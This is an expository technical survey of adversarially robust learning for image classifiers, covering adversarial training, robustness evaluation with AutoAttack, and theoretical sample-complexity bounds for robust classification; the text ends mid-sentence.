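# The data and accuracy costs of adversarially robust learning

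## Robust error, adversarial training and sample complexity

Adversarially robust learning is the branch of machine learning that studies models that must stay correct when someone deliberately alters their inputs. Most results come from image classification, where the attacker changes pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers can train classifiers that withstand many such changes, but those classifiers need more training examples, larger networks and more computation than ordinary ones, and they usually make more mistakes on unaltered images.

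RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes an undefended network for comparison. This network correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker can shift each colour value of every pixel by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

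A linear classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and picks a class by the sign of the total. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 input values. If every weight is +1 or −1 and an attacker moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, the total moves by 3,072ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and moves the total by about √3072 · ε, or 55ε. Deep networks often behave almost linearly close to a given image, so a classifier that copes well with random noise may still fail completely against chosen changes.

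### Standard error and robust error

Let $D$ be the distribution from which examples come, each a pair of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, and let $f$ be a classifier. The standard error is the probability that $f$ misclassifies a fresh, unmodified example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For the robust error, let $U(x)$ be the perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of $x$ that the adversary may choose from. An example now counts as an error if even one point in its perturbation set gets the wrong label:

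$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big]$$

Robust error differs from standard error only in the maximum inside the average. Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus the corresponding error. Because $U(x)$ includes the unmodified $x$, the robust error is never smaller than the standard error, but it can be far larger. The undefended network above, for example, has a standard error of about 5% and a robust error of 100%. Both can be true because the inputs on which a classifier fails can have a tiny total probability under $D$ and still lie close to almost every typical input, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

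The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary can look at each example before choosing how to change it. If the maximum were outside, the adversary would have to commit to one rule for altering images before seeing any of them.

Most work uses one of two perturbation sets. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every input whose values each differ from the original's by at most ε. The ℓ2 ball contains every input whose Euclidean distance from the original is at most ε. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 radii are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Within the ℓ2 radius, an attacker can change one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. Within the ℓ∞ radius, an attacker can change all of them by 8/255, which is a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. Robust accuracy is correspondingly lower for ℓ∞. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*,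 found a mean of 53.44% over 98 defended models on the ℓ∞ leaderboard and 76.36% over 20 models on the ℓ2 leaderboard, although these are not the same models.

Both formulas keep the label $y$ fixed while the input changes, so the radius has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. At an ℓ∞ radius above 0.5, the attacker could turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier could be robust. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, chose the leaderboard's radii with this in mind. They also describe robustness within these radii as necessary but not sufficient, since a real adversary could instead rotate or recolour an image.

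### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to minimize the robust error directly. The count of errors has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as

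$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The outer minimum is ordinary training on attacked images. Each training step runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, not the weights. It gives the direction in which each colour value should move to make the network more wrong.
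3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction, then clip any value that has left the ball back to its edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Update the weights by gradient descent on the altered images, with their original labels.

The search in steps 2 to 4 goes by the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD, even though it climbs the loss. One iteration is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{U(x)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

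where $\Pi$ is the clipping. Only the sign of the gradient enters because, in an ℓ∞ ball, moving every value by the same amount raises a linear function fastest. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on the 0–255 scale. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of full length. At large radii, networks that trained against FGSM learned to handle its narrow range of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD.

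PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss is not a concave function of the image. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places but at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The weight update in step 5 also lacks a full guarantee. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the exact inner maximum is a valid descent direction when the loss is continuously differentiable. Neither condition quite holds here, so the support for the method is that the adversarial loss falls in practice.

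An ordinary training step needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), adversarial training with $K$ attack steps needs $K+1$ of each, so seven attack steps mean eight times as many passes. Clock time can grow by less. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19.25 seconds for a standard pass through the training set and 123.85 seconds with 20-step PGD, which is 6.4 times as long rather than the 21 times that the pass count would suggest. Extra processors cannot run the attack steps on a batch in parallel, because each step starts from the previous step's perturbation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) describes a variant that reduces computation by taking the image gradient from the same backward pass as the weight update. It trains on each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up.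 Once trained, a robust network needs no more computation to classify an image than an undefended one of the same size.

### Measuring robust accuracy

An attack that finds a misclassified point in $U(x)$ proves that the classifier fails on $x$, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is NP-hard to compute even for very small networks. The bound can be loose. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% standard accuracy, scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

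Some networks withstand an attack without being robust. If a network assigns almost all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is nearly zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its decisions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a network with a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. Its accuracy was 89.48% under an improved PGD on the cross-entropy, but 0.00% when the same search used a loss unaffected by the scale of the scores.

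Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one for each of those losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than 10 points. AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool.

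RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted models. It excludes models that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimization inside each prediction, since those features often obstruct attacks without adding much robustness. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry at radius 8/255 had 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the leaderboard also records the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved. The second-place model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, above the leader, but 73.10% under an attack that works around its unusual extra component. Another entry drops from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker also tries perturbations computed on a related network.

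All these figures hold for one perturbation radius. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack accuracies of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255 for a small network with ten-step PGD training.

### Sample complexity and the robust generalization gap

Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a learner needs to reach a given error with a given probability, such as an error of at most 1% in 95 out of 100 draws of the training set. It can be defined for standard or robust error. Robust sample complexity is never smaller than standard sample complexity, since a classifier with at most 1% robust error also has at most 1% standard error. How much larger it is depends on the assumptions about the data. Some results concern one specific distribution, while others cover every distribution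 and are expressed through the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and concluded that a model needs more samples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone.

In experiments, a shortage of data typically appears as a robust generalization gap, which is the robust error on test data minus the robust error on training data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and found that it classified the training images almost perfectly, even under attack. On test images its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its standard test accuracy was around 87%, so it was mostly the robustness that failed to generalize. The 40-point difference between standard and robust test accuracy is separate from the robust generalization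 gap, because it compares two kinds of accuracy on the same images. On MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, the same method reached about 90% robust accuracy with little generalization gap. The robust generalization gap can also widen as training goes on, an effect known as robust overfitting.

### The same maximum in a learned proxy

The maximum error can also matter without a malicious adversary, when a system optimizes a proxy. A proxy is a learned function that is optimized in place of the quantity people actually want, such as a reward model trained to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. Write $r(x)$ for the true value of an input and $\hat r(x)$ for the proxy's estimate. Training makes the error $\hat r(x)-r(x)$ small on average over typical inputs, but a search for the input with the highest $\hat r(x)$ does not draw a typical one. Since $\hat r(x)$ is the true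 value plus the error, the search tends to select both inputs of high value and inputs that the proxy overrates. In general, the error at the selected input is limited only by the largest error in the region the search can reach. A small average error does not prevent a large error there, as was also true of the CIFAR-10 network. The analogy is imperfect because the search may go far beyond a small ball around a known input, and the true value changes along the way, whereas a classifier's correct label is assumed to stay the same.

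### Existence, data and training

Poor robust accuracy can have several causes, and arguments about the cost of robustness often run them together.

A classifier that is both robust and accurate may not exist. If the perturbation sets of a cat picture and a dog picture share a point, every classifier fails on at least one of the two. Without such overlaps, some function has zero robust error, but the chosen type of network may be too small to represent it. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks could learn to classify accurately from unmodified images.

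The training set may also contain too little information to identify a good classifier, even when one exists. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to find one, and lower bounds on it apply to every learning algorithm, however much computation the algorithm uses.

Finally, training may produce a worse classifier even when the data are sufficient, since neither the search for perturbations nor the descent on the weights is guaranteed to find the best solution. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Schmidt and colleagues, the network did fit its training images under attack, which rules out a failure to fit the training data. Its 47% accuracy under attack on new images could still mean that the dataset is too small for any method, or that this method arrived at a poor function among the many that fit the data.

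## The extra samples needed in simple Gaussian and binary data models

The distribution that CIFAR-10's images come from is unknown, so nobody can prove directly that the dataset is too small for robust learning. Schmidt and colleagues instead studied two artificial distributions, one Gaussian and one binary, that are simple enough to analyse completely. In both, a single training example is enough for a low standard error. In the Gaussian model, every learning algorithm needs many more examples to reach a low robust error. In the binary model, linear classifiers need many more, but a simple non-linear classifier does not.

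### The Gaussian model

An input in this model is a list of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The positive class has its centre at a vector $\theta$ and the negative class at $-\theta$. Each input is the centre of its class plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,\qquad g\sim N(0,I)$$

Here $\theta$ is a class centre, not a network's weights. Its Euclidean length is $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$, which is much larger than 1 when $d$ is large. A single coordinate therefore gives almost no information about the class, but all the coordinates together give a lot, because the summed signal grows in proportion to $d$ and the summed noise only in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt d$.

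A learner with one training example $(x,y)$ can use $w=yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier. This vector is mostly noise, but it points slightly towards $\theta$, which is enough to classify most new examples correctly when added up over $d$ coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, this classifier has a standard classification error of at most 1% with high probability.

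An ℓ∞ attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Noise in $w$ greatly increases this sum without improving the agreement with $\theta$, so a robust classifier needs $w$ to be roughly right in most coordinates. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each coordinate of $w$ from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The noise falls to about 1, the size of the signal, once $n$ reaches $\sigma^2$, which is of order $\sqrt d$.

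The formal result for the averaging rule makes this precise. With $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$, it has a robust error of at most 1% if

$$n \ge 64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d \qquad\text{for}\qquad \tfrac14 d^{-1/4}\le\varepsilon\le\tfrac14 .$$

For smaller $\varepsilon$, one example is enough, so robustness to very small perturbations requires no extra data. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows as $\sqrt d$, while standard learning still needs only one.

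A cleverer algorithm cannot do much better. When $\sigma = c_1 d^{1/4}$ and

$$n\le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, the expected robust error of every learning algorithm is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has a robust error of ½, so below this number of samples learning achieves essentially nothing. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of order $\log d$.

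### Why every classifier fails

The proof draws each coordinate of $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution, so $\theta$ has length close to $\sqrt d$. It then derives what a learner that knows this distribution could infer about $\theta$ from $n$ examples.

1. Multiply each training input by its label. All $n$ examples become noisy copies of $\theta$. Let $\bar z$ be their average. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of $\theta$ given the data is Gaussian, with mean $\mu'=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$ and variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n}$ in each coordinate.
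2. A fresh positive example is $\theta$ plus noise. Given the training data, it therefore follows a Gaussian with mean $\mu'$. A fresh negative example follows a Gaussian with mean $-\mu'$ and the same spread.
3. The attacker subtracts $\mu'$ from every positive example and adds $\mu'$ to every negative one. Both classes now follow the same Gaussian, centred at zero.
4. Any classifier divides the input space into a region where it answers +1 and a region where it answers −1. It gets a positive example wrong with the probability of the second region and a negative example wrong with the probability of the first. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the average error is exactly ½.

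The attack in step 3 is only permitted if no coordinate of $\mu'$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. Before the data arrive, each coordinate of $\mu'$ is a normal variable with variance $n/(\sigma^2+n)$. The expected robust error of any algorithm is therefore at least

$$\frac12\,\Pr_{v\sim N(0,I)}\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\max_i |v_i|\le\varepsilon\right].$$

The learner cannot undo the attack, even though it can also compute $\mu'$ and so predict exactly what the attacker will do. It would have to add $\mu'$ to the positive examples and subtract it from the negative ones, which requires their labels. Extra computing power does not help either, because step 4 holds for every way of dividing the space.

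The attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier, because a single vector computed from the training data defeats every learner that used those data. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with the observation that perturbations computed on one neural network often fool another. The attack also moves every member of a class by the same amount, which is equivalent to moving the class centres. The lower bound therefore also applies when the class centres shift by up to $\varepsilon$ per coordinate at test time, even if nobody alters individual inputs.

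As $n$ grows, $\mu'$ approaches $\theta$. The attacker in this proof has to cancel all $d$ standard normal coordinates, the largest of which is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$, and this is why the lower bound contains a factor of $\log d$.

### A worked example

When $d=10^8$, $\sigma=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.9$, the standard deviation of the random noise in each coordinate is more than 55 times the most the attacker can add.

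With one training example, the weight vector is $\theta$ plus noise, and its length is about $\sqrt{d(1+\sigma^2)} = 10^4\times\sqrt{2501}\approx 5.0\times10^5$. Its inner product with $\theta$ is about $d=10^8$, or about 200 after the weight vector is scaled to length 1. The noise in a test example has a standard deviation of 50 in the direction of the weight vector, so the classifier errs when a normal variable falls more than $200/50=4$ standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 0.003%.

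Under attack, the same classifier fails on practically every input. The absolute weights of the scaled vector sum to about 7,979, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.9 can move the score by $0.9\times 7{,}979\approx 7{,}181$, while a typical score is 200. Changes of 0.025 per coordinate would flip the classification of about half of the inputs.

For 50 examples, the lower bound depends on $n/(\sigma^2+n)=50/2550$, whose square root is 0.140. The attack in the proof works if no coordinate of $v$ exceeds $0.9/0.140=6.43$ in absolute value. A given coordinate exceeds this with probability about $1.3\times10^{-10}$. Over $10^8$ coordinates, the expected number that do is about 0.013, so the attack works with probability 98.7%. Every learner therefore has an expected robust error of at least 49.4%.

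Yet a classifier that used $\theta$ itself as the weight vector would be robust. Its typical score would be $10^4$ after scaling. The attacker could remove about 7,181 of this, but the remaining 2,819 would be 56 standard deviations of the noise, so the robust error would be practically zero. After 50 examples, the learner does not have enough information about $\theta$ to find such a classifier.

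The bound falls quickly after this point, to about 25% at 62 samples and almost zero at 100, because the attacker can no longer cancel the largest coordinates. But an attacker who leaves a few large coordinates uncancelled may still succeed if what remains is small compared with the noise. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, included these cases and obtained the exact minimum error for every $n$, which closes the gap of $\log d$. In this example, their formula gives a minimum robust error of about 49% at 100 samples, 27% at 200 and 2% at 300. Reaching 1% takes roughly 310 samples, while a single sample is enough for a standard error of 0.003%.

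The best learner in their analysis adjusts the average of the examples before using it. It starts from $\mu'$, sets every coordinate smaller than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude to zero and moves the others towards zero by $\varepsilon$. The attacker can cancel a small coordinate entirely, so giving it any weight only adds to what the attacker can exploit. Plain averaging needs about 2,850 samples to reach a robust error of 1% in this example, about nine times as many.

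The example uses a very large dimension because the gap grows slowly with dimension. For $d=3{,}072$, as in a CIFAR-10 image, with the same $\varepsilon$ and a noise level at which one example gives 1% standard error, robust learning needs about two dozen samples by the exact formula.

### The binary model

The second distribution of Schmidt and colleagues, called the Bernoulli model, resembles MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Every coordinate of an input and of $\theta$ is +1 or −1. In the positive class each input coordinate matches $\theta$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$, and in the negative class it matches $-\theta$ with that probability. The parameter $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$, which makes standard classification as easy as in the Gaussian model. At $d=10^8$, for instance, $\tau$ can be as low as 0.0123. Each coordinate then matches only 51.2% of the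 time, but one training example still gives a standard classification error of at most 1%.

Linear classifiers again need extra samples to be robust. Even with the correct weights $\theta$, a linear classifier has an average score of only $2\tau d$, which an attacker can reduce by $\varepsilon d$. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, or 0.037 in this example, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, regardless of its weights or the amount of training data. For smaller $\varepsilon$, a linear classifier can be robust, but its expected robust error stays close to ½ unless the number of samples is at least of order $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$. Since the relevant $\varepsilon$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$, this is again about $\sqrt d$ samples, up to a logarithmic factor.

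The binary model needs no extra samples if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to +1 if it is zero or more and to −1 otherwise. An attacker who can change a value by less than 1 cannot push +1 below zero or −1 up to zero. Rounding therefore restores the original input exactly, and the classifier learned from a single example keeps its 1% error for every $\varepsilon<1$. No such step exists for the Gaussian model, where an input can take any value and a slightly altered one looks like any other. The Gaussian lower bound already covers non-linear classifiers.

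The two distributions are equally easy to learn with standard training, but one needs about $\sqrt d$ times as many samples as the other to learn robustly. A dataset on which standard training works well may therefore be easy or hard for robust training.

### Experiments from 2018 on three image datasets

Schmidt and colleagues also tested how robust accuracy depends on the size of the training set. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with more than 600,000 training images. From each dataset they drew class-balanced random subsets of increasing size, each containing all the smaller ones. They trained convolutional networks on each subset, with and without PGD attacks of various radii, and tested them against a 20-step PGD attack. For every subset size and test radius, they report the best accuracy over all training radii and network sizes, because they were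 studying the dataset rather than any particular network.

On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took significantly more images with an attack than without one. The evidence is clearest on SVHN, which is large enough for the curves to flatten, and where standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 was harder to interpret because no method known at the time exceeded 50% accuracy even against a mild attack. The test used a single type of attack and predates AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies may be too high. It also covered only the training methods of 2018, and a better method might need fewer images.

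A further experiment tested the binary model's prediction on MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The researchers replaced the network's first layer with two fixed filters. One outputs zero for every pixel below $\varepsilon$, and the other for every pixel below $1-\varepsilon$, so small changes to a black pixel affect neither. Networks with these filters needed significantly fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy. With no other change to the architecture or training algorithm, the filters brought robustness against perturbations of up to 0.1 close to the best results of the time.

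The original network could have learned such filters itself, so the change did not expand what it could represent. The change built in a fact about MNIST that the network would otherwise have had to learn from data. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values are spread over the whole range, the filters made no significant difference. Robustness on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on other images.

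### Exact rates for Gaussian data

The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues cover class centres of one particular length, low noise of equal size in every direction, and ℓ∞ perturbations. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) allow any class centre $\mu$, any noise covariance and any perturbation set that is convex and symmetric around the original input.

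Their results depend on one number, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio $r$. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, it is

$$r = 2\,\|\mu-z\|_2,$$

where $z$ is the permitted perturbation that brings the two classes closest together. Without an attacker, $z$ is zero and $r$ is the ordinary distance between the class centres. A classifier that knows $\mu$ can achieve a robust error equal to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $r/2$, and no classifier can do better.

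Dan and colleagues use two distributions to illustrate why the ordinary distance is not enough to determine the robust error. In the first, the centre has the value $6/\sqrt d$ in every coordinate. In the second, it has the value 6 in the first coordinate and zero elsewhere. Both centres have length 6, so both distributions allow a standard error of about one in a billion. An ℓ∞ attacker with $\varepsilon=6/\sqrt d$ can erase the first centre and raise the robust error to ½, but barely changes the second when $d$ is large. ℓ∞ perturbations therefore do more damage when the evidence for a class consists of many weak signals than when it consists of one strong signal.

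For learning from $n$ samples, Dan and colleagues measure the excess robust error, meaning the amount by which a learner's robust error exceeds the best possible one. Their main result is that the best algorithm's worst-case excess is of order

$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac dn,$$

up to lower-order terms in $r$. They prove that no algorithm can beat this rate and give an efficient one that achieves it. Standard learning follows the same formula with the ordinary distance in place of $r$. In this sense, robust learning is as hard as standard learning after the attacker has moved the classes closer together.

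An ℓ2 attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ reduces the distance between each centre and zero from $\|\mu\|$ to $\|\mu\|-\varepsilon$. By the formula, this multiplies the excess error by about $\exp(\varepsilon\|\mu\|-\varepsilon^2/2)$. With $\|\mu\|=4$, this factor is 2.6 for $\varepsilon=0.25$, 33 for $\varepsilon=1$ and about 400 for $\varepsilon=2$. Because the excess error falls as $1/n$, the number of samples needed to reach a given excess error rises by the same factor. Dan and colleagues show that the penalty can range from a constant to a factor exponential in $d$.

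They also found that, as the data grow, plain averaging approaches the classifier with the lowest standard error, which generally does not have the lowest robust error. In their simulation with 50 dimensions and up to 12,800 samples, the excess robust error of plain averaging levelled off above zero, while their own algorithm's kept falling. But their algorithm must invert a covariance matrix estimated from the data, which requires more samples than dimensions. The $\sqrt d$ gap of Schmidt and colleagues arises with far fewer samples than dimensions, so the newer rates complement the older result.

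### Linear classification of separated data

Gaussian classes always overlap, and in the results of Dan and colleagues, robust learning needs more samples because the best robust error is higher than the best standard error. For robust learning to need $d$ times as many samples, the best robust error has to be about $d$ times the best standard error. This might suggest that robust learning needs no extra samples when both errors are zero.

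*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) shows that robust linear classification can need more samples than standard linear classification even when the classes are well separated. The paper assumes that some linear classifier has zero robust error at the chosen radius, and that the data have a large margin, meaning the gap between the classes is not too small compared with the diameter of the whole dataset. Under these conditions, a classical algorithm that places the boundary as far as possible from both classes has an expected standard error of order $1/n$ with $n$ training samples, whatever the dimension $d$. However, for every learning algorithm there is a distribution satisfying the same conditions on which its expected robust error is at least of order $d/n$. This holds for all ℓp perturbations with $p>1$, including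 ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

A geometric example shows why robustness needs extra samples. Suppose two groups of points in a plane are separated by an empty strip exactly twice as wide as the attack radius. Many lines, including tilted ones, stay inside the strip and classify every point correctly, but only the line along the middle keeps the full radius away from both groups. To find that line, a learner has to see points right at the edges of the strip, and the number it needs grows with the dimension $d$. Points far from the edges are enough for accuracy but do not determine where the robust boundary lies.

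Most of the extra samples become unnecessary if the strip is wider than it has to be. When the data remain separable by an additional margin $\gamma$ beyond the attack radius, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm with an expected robust error of order $\Delta^2/(\gamma^2 n)$, where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the data. This bound does not depend explicitly on the dimension. The algorithm is a robust version of the perceptron. It goes through the examples once and applies the worst perturbation to each. If the current classifier gets the perturbed example wrong, the algorithm adds that example times its label to the weights. The guarantee becomes useless as $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero, which is consistent with the lower bound.

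Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that many real tasks have well-separated classes. Separation ensures that a robust classifier exists, but whether finding one takes extra data depends on how far the separation exceeds the attack radius. Their theorems concern linear classifiers, and the positive result extends to kernel methods, which are linear classifiers in a transformed space. The theorems do not cover deep networks.

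### What the lower bounds imply for real data

The Gaussian lower bound proves that a classifier can be vulnerable without any fault in its design or training. Any family of distributions that contains the Gaussian one is at least as hard to learn robustly.

But the bound is an average over all possible centres $\theta$. It implies that every algorithm does badly for some centres, whereas a real dataset has only one distribution. An algorithm that favoured the right centre would need little data. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this. Convolutional networks already build in some knowledge about images, and the thresholding filters for MNIST show that one correct assumption can greatly reduce the data needed. They also note that real images may have less noise than the model assumes, which would make robust learning easier. Xiong and colleagues raise a similar concern about the whole field,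 since most of the proofs they reviewed rely on simple synthetic distributions with assumptions that real datasets do not meet.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites a rate for a different setting, where distributions need only be smooth in a certain sense and attacks are fixed in advance rather than adapted to the classifier. The error is of the order of the larger of two terms, one that shrinks as the data grow and does not depend on the attack, and one that depends on the attack radius and does not shrink with more data. The attack therefore sets a minimum error but does not slow learning before that minimum is reached. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, across all distributions, the worst case needs no more samples with an attacker than without, up to a constant factor. This is compatible with the Gaussian gap,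 because the distributions that are hardest for standard learning are far harder than the Gaussian model, which standard learning can solve with a single example.

The theorems make a shortage of data a plausible explanation for poor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they do not establish how many images would be enough. In the Gaussian model, the extra samples can be unlabelled, a result that Dan and colleagues credit to three papers from 2019.

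## Sample bounds that hold for every data distribution

Learning theory can also bound the number of samples needed without assuming anything about the distribution, and since 2018 several groups have applied this approach to robust error. In this setting, choosing the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set can fail no matter how many examples there are. If two 2026 preprints are correct, a majority vote over many such classifiers needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

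### PAC learning and VC dimension

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The learner has a class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of one architecture, and $n$ training examples from an unknown distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, it must output a classifier whose error exceeds that of the best member of the class by at most $\eta$. (Many papers write ε for this allowed excess error, but here ε is the attack radius.) The number $n$ may depend on $\eta$ and $\delta$, but the same $n$ must work for every distribution. Robust PAC learning is the same task with robust error in place of standard error.

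In the realizable setting, some member of the class has zero error, so the learner must reach an error of at most $\eta$. The agnostic setting does not assume such a member exists, so the learner only has to come within $\eta$ of the lowest error in the class.

The number of samples needed depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension, $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, is the size of the largest set of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers on a line that label points +1 to the right of some threshold and −1 to the left can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. The VC dimension of half-spaces in $d$ dimensions, meaning linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, is $d$.

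In ordinary PAC learning, the number of samples that the best algorithm needs is of order

$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta}\ \text{ (realizable)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta^2}\ \text{ (agnostic)}.$$

Some robust bounds also involve the dual VC dimension, $d^*_{\mathrm{VC}}$, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of labels is assigned to some point. Given two thresholds on a line, any point that gets +1 from the right-hand one also gets +1 from the left-hand one. One of the four combinations is therefore missing, so the dual VC dimension of thresholds is also 1. In general it can be as large as $2^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+1}-1$, but for half-spaces it is only $d$.

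### Uniform convergence

An ordinary learner can come close to the rates above by choosing the member of the class with the fewest training errors. This works because of uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, the training error is close to the true error for all members at once. The member that does best on the training set is therefore also nearly the best overall. The robust counterpart, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), chooses the member with the lowest robust error on the training set. Adversarial training approximates RERM. If robust errors also converged uniformly, RERM would be a good robust learner.

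Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied how fast this convergence is. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. Each training example gets a random sign $\sigma_i$, and the complexity is the average correlation between these signs and the best-matching function in the class:

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_f\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

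Up to constants, this quantity for the loss determines the largest gap between training loss and true loss over the whole class. For linear classifiers whose weights have ℓp norm at most $W$, Yin and colleagues prove that an ℓ∞ attack increases the complexity by at most

$$\varepsilon W\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n},$$

and that the total is never below a constant fraction of this term. The term comes from the $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ that the attacker can take off every score, since a weight vector of Euclidean length $W$ can have $\|w\|_1$ as large as $W\sqrt d$. A limit on the Euclidean length ($p=2$) therefore leaves a factor of $\sqrt d$, while a limit on $\|w\|_1$ itself ($p=1$) removes the dependence on dimension. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to perturbations in any ℓp norm and determines when the dimension-dependent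 term appears.

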